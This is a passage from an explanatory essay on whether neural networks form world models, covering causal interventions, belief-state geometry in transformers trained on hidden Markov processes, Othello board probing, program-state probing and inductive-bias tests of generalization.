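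An edit that has no effect can also mislead researchers, since the model may still use the latent they edited. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which other pathways compensate for a disabled one. In a transformer, later layers can also restore the old value from earlier, unedited tokens. Li and colleagues think this is why edits to a model of the board game Othello worked better across several layers than in one.

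A third problem is that researchers can make interventions succeed by being too flexible about where they look. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that compare a network with a hypothetical algorithm. The researcher applies a reversible function to the activations to expose a variable, swaps the variable's value between runs, and then undoes the function. The score is the share of swaps that change the network's output just as they would change the algorithm's. The paper proves that if any reversible function is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, flexible functions gave a score of 100% even for language models with random weights. The proof doesn't apply to linear functions, and the function needed for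 a perfect match became simpler as training went on. Interventions can therefore still be informative if researchers limit the function in advance and justify the limit.

### Two senses of "causal"

When a swap works, people often call the latent "causal", but the causes and effects they refer to are all inside the network. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) uses the word this way to distinguish "correlational" probes, which test whether a property is present in the activations, from "causal" ones, which test how the model uses it.

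*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies causes in the process that produced the data. In one example, the weather affects the forecast, and both affect whether an employee brings an umbrella. The intervention do(Forecast = sun) forces the weather station to predict sun whatever the weather. Employees would then leave their umbrellas at home, but this would not change whether it rains.

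The two senses differ in the network that keeps only the needle entry. Setting its latent from HIGH to LOW raises the forecast from 12.5% to 62.5%, so the latent is a cause of the forecast. Pushing the real needle from HIGH to LOW leaves the chance of a storm at 27.5%, so the needle is not a cause of the storm. A successful intervention on the network can therefore identify a latent that matches something other than a cause of the storm.

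More interventions of this kind wouldn't help. Three different worlds could have produced the stripped-down log, and networks trained on it in each world could have identical parameters. Any change to their activations would then have the same effect in all three networks, so the results can't depend on which world produced the log.

### Criteria for using a world model

Li and colleagues define a language model as having a world model if a simple function of its activations gives a simplified picture of the world. They call the world model "learned" if no equally simple function of the input gives the same picture, and "emergent" if no simple function of the output does. It is "causal" if the picture determines some varying aspect of the output, such as whether a review sounds positive, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it. They allow approximate matches, and suspect that general-purpose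 models will at most have "local" world models, which apply only to some kinds of input.

The "learned" condition is a real restriction because, in many systems with n changing quantities, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single instrument are enough to reconstruct the full state. Finding that state in a network that received a long series of readings may therefore show very little about what the network has learned.

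The network that keeps only the needle entry meets some of these conditions and fails others. Its latent matches the pressure on 90% of days and fully determines the storm forecast. But the latent isn't learned, because the needle entry is already in the input, and it isn't emergent, because the needle reading can be recovered from whether the forecast is 62.5% or 12.5%. If the pressure tends to persist from day to day, a network has to combine many entries to estimate the probability p that the pressure is low. No simple function of the input is likely to do the same, so this latent probably counts as learned. It still isn't emergent, because the chance of a storm is 0.1 + 0.7p, and simple arithmetic recovers p from the forecast.

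A latent that meets all the conditions supports a structural match, but only for states. The match should also cover changes between states. Researchers can test this by checking whether a latent's successive values obey the rules of the process (latent rollout consistency). The inductive-bias probe is a less direct test, in which researchers fine-tune the network on small new tasks and look at how it generalizes.

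Harding sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The system must use that information, so that removing it makes the output worse. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, a researcher moves the activations towards the property's true value and checks whether the output improves. In her example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. In tests of use and misrepresentation, the intervention must leave probe readings for other properties roughly unchanged.

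The third criterion looks like the most relevant one here, because aboutness seemed to require the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. A different problem is that the test assumes an answer to what the latent is about. Suppose the weather station's needle sticks at LOW under high pressure, so that the network forecasts a storm at 62.5% when the true chance is 10%. Moving the latent to its HIGH value lowers the forecast to 12.5%, which is a clear improvement. By this test the latent misrepresents the pressure, although it only copies the needle, and does so correctly. The test gives this result because the researcher chose the pressure as the "true value" to correct towards.

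The requirement to leave other properties unchanged would reveal the problem, because any change to this latent also changes what a probe decodes about the needle. Harding accepts that when two properties are this closely tied, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

### Separating the pressure from the needle

To do better, the researcher needs a log in which the network could tell the pressure and the needle apart. Suppose low pressure lasts until the next day with probability 0.85 and high pressure with probability 0.95, which still makes the pressure low on a quarter of days. Earlier entries are now evidence about today's pressure, and sometimes they contradict the needle:

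| Previous three days | Needle today | Probability of low pressure | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW and STORM each day | LOW | 98% | 79% |
| LOW and STORM each day | HIGH | 38% | 37% |
| HIGH and CALM each day | LOW | 33% | 33% |
| HIGH and CALM each day | HIGH | 1% | 10% |

The second and fourth rows have the same needle reading, so a latent that copies the needle has the same value in both, while a latent that tracks the pressure has very different values. In the second and third rows, the needle readings are opposite but the pressure estimates are close, so only the needle-copying latent should change much.

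The needle and the pressure disagree on only 10% of days in the ordinary log. For testing, the researcher can write new logs in which a coin toss decides the last needle entry, so that it disagrees with the pressure half the time. The network must not train on these logs, or it may learn to rely less on the needle.

On these days, the probe should be scored against the probabilities in the table, which the researcher can calculate from the known rules of the process, and not against the actual pressure. In the second row, a perfect forecaster still thinks high pressure is more likely because it cannot know that the needle is wrong. A probe that reads this estimate correctly will therefore often be wrong about the pressure.

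The remaining correlate is the storm forecast, which rises and falls exactly with p. The researcher can break this link by training the network on a log that also records the season, in which storms follow 80% of low-pressure days in winter but only 40% in summer. The chance of a storm is then 0.1 + 0.7p in winter and 0.1 + 0.3p in summer, so the same pressure estimate leads to different forecasts.

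We can now test whether the latent encodes the pressure or the chance of a storm by taking it from a winter day, when p is 98% and the forecast is 79%, and putting it into a run that ends on a summer day. If it encodes the pressure, the later layers should apply the summer rule to it and forecast a 39% chance of a storm. If it encodes the chance of a storm, the forecast should be 79%.

A forecast of 39% would be good evidence that the latent matches the pressure rather than the needle or the coming storm. It wouldn't show that pressure causes storms. In a simulation, though, the researcher already knows what causes storms because the researcher wrote the rule.

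## What do transformers represent when the hidden process is known?

Researchers who write the data-generating process themselves know its hidden states, and can calculate what an ideal observer should believe about them after any sequence of tokens. They can then look for those beliefs inside a trained network. In small transformers trained on simple processes, the match is often very close, but the evidence gets weaker as the data become more like ordinary text.

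### Updating a belief

Let T(x) be a hidden Markov model's table for token x, written as a matrix: row i, column j holds the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can keep a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state. This list is the belief state. After token x the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

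where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator lists, for each state, the probability that the process emitted x and ended up there. The denominator adds these up to give the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula is Bayes' rule, applied one token at a time. At the weather station, the probability q that the pressure was low was part of a belief state with two entries, q and 1 − q.

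Shai and colleagues illustrate the update with the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through three hidden states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, in that order. S₀ always emits 0, S₁ always emits 1, and S_R emits either token with equal probability.

An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The probability that the process was in S₁ and emitted 1 is 1/3, in which case it is now in S_R. The probability that it was in S_R and emitted 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case it is now in S₀. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀. Suppose the next token is 0. The probability that the process was in S_R and emitted 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability that it was in S₀ and emitted 0 is also 1/3. The first case leads to S₀ and the second to S₁, so the observer now gives each of these states a probability of 1/2.

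| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance the next token is 1 | Chance the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

After "1, 0", the odds for the next token are even again, as they were at the start, but the belief is different, and so is the forecast for the token after that. Researchers can use this difference to tell whether a network encodes the belief or only its forecast for the next token.

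### The Mess3 fractal

The founding experiment, by Shai and colleagues, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. In their version, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits the letter that belongs to the resulting state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

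An observer who starts with no information and sees A gives the A state a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities become 36% for the A state, 59% for the B state and 5% for the C state. Because the three probabilities sum to one, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each letter squeezes the whole triangle towards one corner, and repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller copies of itself.

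Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers in its residual stream, only to predict the next letter. They ran it on every possible sequence of up to ten letters, its maximum input length, and recorded the last layer's activations. They then used linear regression to estimate the correct belief from those activations. When plotted, the estimates reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

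A regression with 64 inputs can partly reproduce whatever shape it is fitted to, so the result needs controls. When the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, the error barely changed. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and sequences, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually as the transformer trained.

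But results on Mess3 can't show whether a transformer represents a belief about the hidden state or only a forecast of the next letter. If b is the probability that the process is in the A state, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.11 + 0.66b, and the same formula holds for B and C. Any linear readout of the next-letter probabilities is therefore also a linear readout of the belief.

The second experiment tested whether the network represents more than the odds of the next bit. The process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, and many of them give the same odds for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variance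 in the network's distances, while distances between next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. So the network represented differences between beliefs even when they didn't affect its prediction of the next bit.

The transformer spread this information across its layers. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded on the activations of all the layers joined into one long vector. This makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next forecast, and later positions in the sequence can use information from earlier layers. The result is slightly weaker evidence than the one for Mess3, because a longer vector gives the regression more variables to fit.

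A transformer could also predict this process perfectly without any linear map from its activations to the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand. Training happens to produce the linear representation, but optimal prediction doesn't guarantee it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes also training transformers to predict their own next hidden activations, to encourage them to form belief states. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, because Shai and colleagues read the activations without changing them.

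### How attention approximates the update

The belief formula works through a sequence in order, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best sum of this kind would be and compared it with small transformers trained on Mess3. If π is the belief before any tokens, the sum at position d is

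π + Σ [P(state at d | token at s) − π], over every position s up to d.

Each token adds a correction, calculated as if the observer had seen no other token. After the letters A, A, with the probabilities above, the older A alone would raise the probability of the A state from 33% to 77%, and the newer A alone would raise it to 85%. Adding both corrections to the starting 33% gives 129% for the A state and −14% for each of the other states, which are not valid probabilities. The correct probability for the A state is 97%.

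The trained networks behaved much as this formula predicts. Attention gave exponentially less weight to tokens further back, almost regardless of which letters they were. The activations just after attention formed a fractal with a different shape from the belief fractal, and the feed-forward layer then transformed it into the belief fractal. A single network can therefore contain two quite different latents about the same hidden process and compute one as an intermediate step toward the other.

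### What a belief leaves out

A transformer's activations depend only on its input. After the letters A, B, the activations are the same whether the Mess3 process is in the A, B or C state, so no latent can equal the hidden state. The latent instead encodes the probabilities an observer should assign to the three states, here 36%, 59% and 5%. In general, a belief state matches the hidden state only as far as the tokens determine it. After "0, 1" in Zero-One-Random, the process must be in S_R, so the belief state gives S_R a probability of 100%.

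Some hidden states leave no trace in the belief at all. Suppose a programmer rewrites Zero-One-Random so that it tosses the coin one step early and stores the result. S_R is now two states, one bound to emit 0 and the other bound to emit 1. The stored result is a cause of the next token, because changing it would change the token. But every sequence is exactly as probable as before, and an observer always gives the two states equal probability, so there is nothing to gain from tracking them separately. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal one. Here that would be the original three-state version, in which the stored coin doesn't exist. (This is the identifiability problem again.)

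In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended this idea to processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. They generalized the model by allowing negative numbers in η and T(x), provided that no sequence has a negative probability. The update formula stays the same, but η is now just a compact vector that determines the forecast for the whole future, not a list of probabilities for hidden states.

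A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, could generate a process called the Bloch Walk, but a classical generator would need infinitely many states. The possible beliefs about the process's state lie on a flat disc. Neither a finite classical generator nor a finite quantum system can produce another process, Moon, but a vector with three entries can still describe it.

The researchers trained transformers and several types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on these processes. In both the transformers and the LSTMs, they found the compact vectors by linear regression, and the angles between pairs of vectors matched the theory with an R² of 0.99 or above. When they tried to fit the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens, the R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon.

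This result does not show that networks tend to learn a compact description instead of the classical generator that made the data, because these processes have no finite classical generator. The classical alternative was an approximation that predicts less accurately, which could explain why networks did not learn it, regardless of its size. A better test would use a process that a large classical generator and a smaller quantum one both produce exactly.

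"Quantum" here describes a geometry. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and an ordinary program can produce Bloch Walk sequences by multiplying matrices. A latent can therefore match the structure of a qubit very closely even when no qubit was involved in producing the data.

### Several hidden processes at once

Most data have more than one cause, and the number of dimensions needed to track every combination of the causes' states grows quickly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes side by side, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. At each step they fused the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. A network would need 242 dimensions to track the joint state of all five processes, but only ten to track each process separately.

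The networks tracked the processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Larger networks, with plenty of room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. The experiment shows that a network can learn separate causes that no single token reveals. It doesn't distinguish beliefs from forecasts, because here the belief about each process corresponds exactly to a forecast of that process's next output.

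It's less clear that separate latents are evidence of separate causes. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a genuine token is evidence about all five processes while a random one is evidence about none. The correct beliefs about the five processes are therefore correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. Even so, within a few hundred training steps the networks settled into a separate representation of about ten dimensions. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. With lighter noise, the separate representation lasted throughout training. So a network may represent parts of the world as more independent than the data justify, at least for a while.

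In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of processes in which each one's output is the other's input. They call these processes agents, though each is only a small automaton with a few internal states. A linear probe of the network's activations recovered the correct beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's encoded belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. This moved the forecast about 98% of the way to what the new combination of beliefs implied, which is good evidence that the network uses each belief and can combine them. The replacement didn't work for every process they tried.

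Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in feedback. This applies even to the simplified weather log in the world where a hidden condition C causes both the needle reading and the storm. We could describe the needle and the weather as two agents responding to each other and forecast just as well. Finding beliefs about two agents in a network therefore doesn't show that two agents produced its data. The proof leaves open which of the possible divisions a transformer will tend to represent.

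Hiding part of the data can also make an observer's beliefs more complicated. In one process, an observer who sees both agents' outputs needs 8 dimensions to represent its beliefs, but an observer who sees only one agent's outputs needs about 22, because the beliefs no longer separate. The activations of trained networks also occupy more dimensions, increasing from an average of 16 to 27. This suggests that separate latents may be hard to find in models trained on text, because text leaves out most of what produced it.

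### Pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text can also track a hidden process whose output first appears in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families long strings of the letters F, Q and V. The strings came from 40 hidden Markov models, including 30 that the researchers designed for the study. The language models' parameters stayed fixed, so the models had to infer the rules from the string itself. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

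From that point on, linear probes could read the correct beliefs from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes did better than the correct next-letter probabilities alone would allow, so the activations held more information than the next-letter forecast. Balcells and colleagues also edited the beliefs over the last ten letters of a string. The models' forecasts shifted towards those implied by the inserted beliefs, while inserting a random belief had no such effect.

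The results are weaker than they first appear, for three reasons that Balcells and colleagues mostly acknowledge:

- The forecasts were often no better than those of a simple predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters.
- Probes also scored surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended on the previous one at most, so some of the score must come from very recent letters.
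- Changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, and the models may be responding only to that part of the edit.

The researchers altered the belief without changing the next-letter probabilities. The alteration carried through to later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected forecasts beyond the next letter.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that the correct belief is easy to decode from a pretrained model. Among the approximate algorithms it compares, a "soft n-gram" belief (an n-gram is a run of n tokens) affects the model's output more than a rule based only on the previous token. The model may therefore rely on something between a full belief update and simple token statistics.

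### Natural-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process in text much closer to prose than strings of three letters. A language model wrote about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The program usually kept the same direction for about 20 tokens and then moved to one of its two neighbors. The direction is a cause of the text in the interventionist sense, since the program sets it from outside and the choice of words changes as a result. It is also hard to detect, because each token carries very little evidence about it.

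Jerpelea then trained a small, 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's belief about the direction with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess at the current direction was right 58% of the time. The ideal observer, which used the exact effect of each direction on the writing, was right 76% of the time.

A second transformer learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. When Jerpelea ran this transformer on the original text, a probe still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the first transformer's score therefore comes from learning how each direction affects the words, and only about 0.08 from learning which direction tends to follow which. That interpretation is plausible because the two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where the order of the ring doesn't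 help.

The first network's activations did reflect the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only those opening stretches so that traces of a previous direction could not affect the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight directions on a ring, the true order fitted the averages best in the first network but did not stand out in the second. This suggests that the first network had learned something about how the hidden cause changes over time, though Jerpelea only read the activations and so can't say whether the network uses what it learned.

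Nobody knows the hidden process behind text that people wrote, so researchers have to search for belief-like shapes without a known correct answer to compare them with. Levinson (2026) searched for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Levinson grouped features that pointed in related directions and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions. A group can fill a triangle without encoding a mixture of possibilities, for instance if each feature covers a different corner. The main test was therefore whether a position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group did.

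Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did, according to the reported scores. Steering, or changing the activations, gave less conclusive results because the random groups responded about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group both passed the predictive test and had a higher steering score than all the random groups. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but a language model could not reliably identify text from near the second-person corner as second person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if they hold up, there is no known process from which to calculate the probabilities the model should have assigned to each grammatical person at each word.

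## Do models of games, programs and streets hold the true state?

Board games, computer programs and street maps are more complicated than strings of three letters but simpler than prose. Researchers can still calculate the true state at every step and compare it with a network's activations. By probing and editing those activations, they often find the true state inside networks trained on such data. But when researchers teach the same kinds of network something new, the networks often generalize as if they were using something cruder than the true state.

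### Decoding an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the center, and the players take turns adding a disc of their own color. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game.

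In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each tile that starts empty. The network never saw the rules or a board, and nothing about the tokens showed that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 games between championship players, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

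Memorization can't explain these results. The researchers trained another network without any games that start with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. At the best layer, nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of tiles, compared with 26.2% for the same probes on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of tiles at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network.

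To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited it. They picked a tile and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed from "white" to "black", repeating this at each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N choices, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Measured against the altered board, the network made an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

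The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is perhaps the best evidence in the study, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no basis for predictions about such boards.

The same technique shows which tiles matter for a given move. Li and colleagues changed the encoded color of each tile in turn and recorded how much the probability the network gave the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, which makes sense because experts care about more than legality.

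### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, but trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white. Converting "mine" to "black" requires reversing the answer on every other move, depending on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum.

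Editing also became simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer changed the owner of a disc, and the network then made 0.10 errors on average. Adding a different vector erased a disc, and the network then made 0.02 errors on average. Without the edits, the average was about 2.7 errors in both cases.

It makes sense that the network encodes ownership. If you swapped the color of every disc and also the player whose turn it is, the same moves would be legal for the rest of the game. In computational mechanics, the two positions therefore belong to the same causal state. A minimal predictor would not distinguish them, although the researchers' first labels did.

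Nanda and colleagues also worked out parts of how the network computes the state of the board. The first round of attention copies information about which tiles players have used. A linear probe distinguishes empty tiles from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. Some attention units draw only on the current player's past moves, and others only on the opponent's.

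The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. But it has to work out each board afresh from the whole list of moves, because updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello transformer with one layer, so adding up evidence from earlier moves may be enough to recover much of the board.

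### Shortcuts

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the right board. This became more common from about move 30. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make each move legal. This suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board before choosing a legal move.

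Late in the game, a network may not need the full board, because few tiles are still empty, most of them are legal moves, and the colors of many discs no longer affect which moves are legal. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for choosing moves, only some of which use the board.

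According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by the researcher jylin04 and colleagues found that an Othello network's internal computations correspond to a "bag of heuristics" and not to a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that if a player has just taken A4 and certain neighboring tiles are occupied, B4 now belongs to that player. A large enough collection of these local rules could still give the right answer for almost every tile, so the network would encode the state of the game correctly without having learned anything as compact as the rule for flipping discs. This weakens Sutskever's argument from compression, because a network with enough capacity may learn a long list of special cases instead.

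Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, which they could match between models without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. The similarity shows that the result doesn't depend on one architecture. But these scores compare the models with each other, not with the true board, and models trained on the same games could have learned the same shortcuts.

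The edits are still the better evidence that an Othello network uses an internal representation of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the network "must be keeping track of the board state" and choosing its moves accordingly. That seems right for the first half of the game but too strong for the second half, when the network can often find the legal moves another way.

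### States that a program passes through

A running program also has a state that changes with each instruction. In Jin and Rinard's experiment on latent causal probing, a program moves a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text gives the grid before the program runs, the grid afterwards, and then the program, but never the grids in between. Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million of these texts, and it then wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new pairs of grids.

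They then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each instruction. For these tests they replaced the final grid in the text with the initial one, because the final grid showed where the robot would end up.

To measure how much a probe works out by itself, Jin and Rinard gave the same instructions invented meanings, such as making "turn right" turn the robot left. They trained another probe to read the states the robot would pass through under these meanings. The two tasks are equally hard for a probe, but only the true meanings shaped the text that the language model learned from. If the probe trained on the true meanings does better, the difference must come from the language model.

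| Steps in the program | Accuracy on true meanings | Advantage over invented meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | about 51% | about 15 points |
| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 | about 58% | about 7 points |

The figures are for the largest probe. It can reach most of the same accuracy for meanings that the language model never encountered, so the plain scores greatly exaggerate what the model learned. The scores are also misleading because the model contributed less at the steps where accuracy was higher.

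The rows are separate because the training text doesn't completely determine what happens early in a program. Training programs had six to ten instructions, and the text showed the grid only after the last one, so it never showed a grid after fewer than six steps. Jin and Rinard give the example of a language in which "put marker" sends the robot to a random place and "turn right" brings it back, puts down the marker and turns it. A program containing both instructions in that order would end in the same grid as before. The model favored the ordinary intermediate states even where its training data left other possibilities open.

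This is a better control than probing an untrained network, which doesn't test whether the probe benefits from richer activations in general. But Jin and Rinard changed what the probe had to read and didn't change the activations, so the experiment can't show that the model uses the intermediate states to write programs. The method also requires an alternative meaning that would have produced different text, and that is hard to find for most of what people write about.

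### Routes through New York

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a model trained on taxi routes through New York. It predicted routes almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its behavior was incoherent.

For a driver, the state is the taxi's current location. Two routes that lead to the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys. A model can treat such routes inconsistently and still usually predict a valid next turn, especially if most of its test routes resemble routes in its training data. When researchers reconstruct a map from all of the model's predictions, the inconsistencies appear as streets that couldn't exist.

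The 2024 study examined the outputs of a fixed model. Vafa next studied how a model behaves when it has to learn a new task, since people usually want a world model so they can apply it to new problems.

### What a network generalizes by

The inductive-bias probe that Vafa and colleagues developed for this purpose works without reading any activations. For a process with a finite set of states, the steps are as follows:

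1. Toss a coin for each state to give it a label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it ends in.
3. Ask the network to label other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, and compare the network's answers for pairs of sequences.

If f(x) is the fine-tuned network's label for sequence x, the two scores are

R-IB = P(f(x) = f(x′), given that x and x′ end in the same state)

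D-IB = 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′), given that x and x′ end in different states).

The first measures whether the network respects the state, by giving the same label to sequences that share it, and the second whether it distinguishes between states, by giving them different labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label respects states perfectly but never distinguishes them, while one that labels sequences more or less at random distinguishes states but doesn't respect them.

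The scores have an advantage over ordinary probes because they depend only on whether two sequences end in the same state, not on whether the network encodes an Othello board as black and white or as mine and yours.

The simplest test used a line of five positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. A sequence starts at position 1, and each token means "left", "right" or "stay". The only illegal tokens are "left" at position 1 and "right" at position 5. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, so a network that has learned a label for one should give the other the same label.

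For Othello, the researchers used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders. Two ordinary games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could match them just by recognizing reordered lists.

| Network and task | R-IB, trained | R-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five-position line | 0.483 | 0.268 | 0.677 | 0.742 |
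| LSTM, five-position line | 0.782 | 0.456 | 0.921 | 0.718 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.610 | 0.681 |

"Trained" networks had learned to predict the next token before fine-tuning, while "untrained" ones started from random parameters. The trained transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But when the transformer was fine-tuned on new labels, its earlier training on Othello moves made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and more likely to treat different boards alike. On the line, prediction training made it better at treating identical positions alike but slightly worse at distinguishing different ones.

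### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together states that allow the same next tokens. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three tokens, and two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The researchers therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal tokens and pairs with different ones. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal tokens and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. On the line, it scored 0.626 and 0.710. All five types of network they tested showed a similar gap.

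In a related test, networks fine-tuned to draw the whole board often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. In those cases, the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

As at the weather station, a transformer can merge such states because it can reread the sequence. To predict the next token on the line, it only has to distinguish the left end, the right end and the positions in between. An LSTM can't reread the sequence, so it has to store its exact position at each step. This may be why the LSTM and the other networks that read sequences step by step did better than the transformer on the line, though they had no consistent advantage on Othello.

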